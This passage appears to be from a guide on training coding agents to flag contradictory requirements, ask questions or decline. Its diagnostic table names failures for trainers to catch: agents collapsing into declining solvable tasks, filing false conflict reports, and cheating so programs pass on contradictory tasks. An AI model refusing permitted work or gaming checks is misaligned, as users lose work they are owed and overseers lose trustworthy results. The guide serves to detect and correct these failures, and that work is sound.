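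Another option is to leave the decision to decline until after training. Chen and Li train only for correct answers, then withhold any answer whose uncertainty score exceeds a cutoff chosen on labelled problems. On difficult mathematics problems, this lowered wrong submissions from 30.3 to 5.8 percent. Che and colleagues have the model answer every question and state its confidence, reward both accuracy and well-calibrated confidence, and apply a cutoff later. In their smaller model, this raised the share of questions answered from 47 to about 80 percent and accuracy from 43 to 69 percent.

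A coding agent could use an uncertainty score to decide when to hold back a program, but the score doesn't identify which requirements conflict. On every task, a trainer could have the agent write a program, its best conflict report, and the probability that the task is impossible. The trainer could then choose the probability cutoff for sending the report. None of these studies tested that design.

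### Checks during training

Before a run, the trainer can sample the starting model to estimate p, h and how often each response appears. The trainer should also calculate the average reward a model would get by always giving the same response. If always reporting or always asking would come close to the best possible average, the payoffs need to change.

During the run, the trainer should test the agent on a fixed set of matched tasks kept out of the training data, like the three versions of the duplicates task. A collapse can happen within ten steps, so the early tests should be frequent. It also helps to make the agent write programs for solvable tasks that it would otherwise decline. If those programs are usually correct, the agent can still solve the tasks but has stopped attempting them.

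An early fall in conflict reports may be temporary, so the trainer should look at the sampled answers as well as the agent's most likely response. If reports still appear and more of them name the right conflict, the run may recover. If they have disappeared from every group, more steps are unlikely to bring them back.

| Symptom | Likely fault | Remedy to try |
|---|---|---|
| More conflict reports on hard tasks with a known solution | reports earn pay without a check, or a false one costs too little | check every report and raise d |
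| More passes on contradictory tasks | cheating pays nearly as well as reporting, or some labels are wrong | inspect the passing programs, then block the cheats or correct the labels |
| No reports in any group on contradictory tasks | the agent never samples one | add worked examples or put a written report in each group |
| Accurate reports on contradictory tasks, but false ones on easy complete tasks | correct reports earn too much | lower b or add complete tasks |
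| Average reward rises while the agent attempts fewer solvable tasks | collapse into declining | lower the penalty for wrong programs, or set the cutoff for declining after training |
| Conflict reports about open choices | wrong labels, or too few underspecified tasks | recheck the labels and add underspecified tasks |
| Questions on complete tasks | questions cost too little, or the simulated user always helps | raise the cost and include users who can't answer |
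| A stated assumption with every program | needless assumptions cost nothing | charge for assumptions that do not separate reasonable readings |
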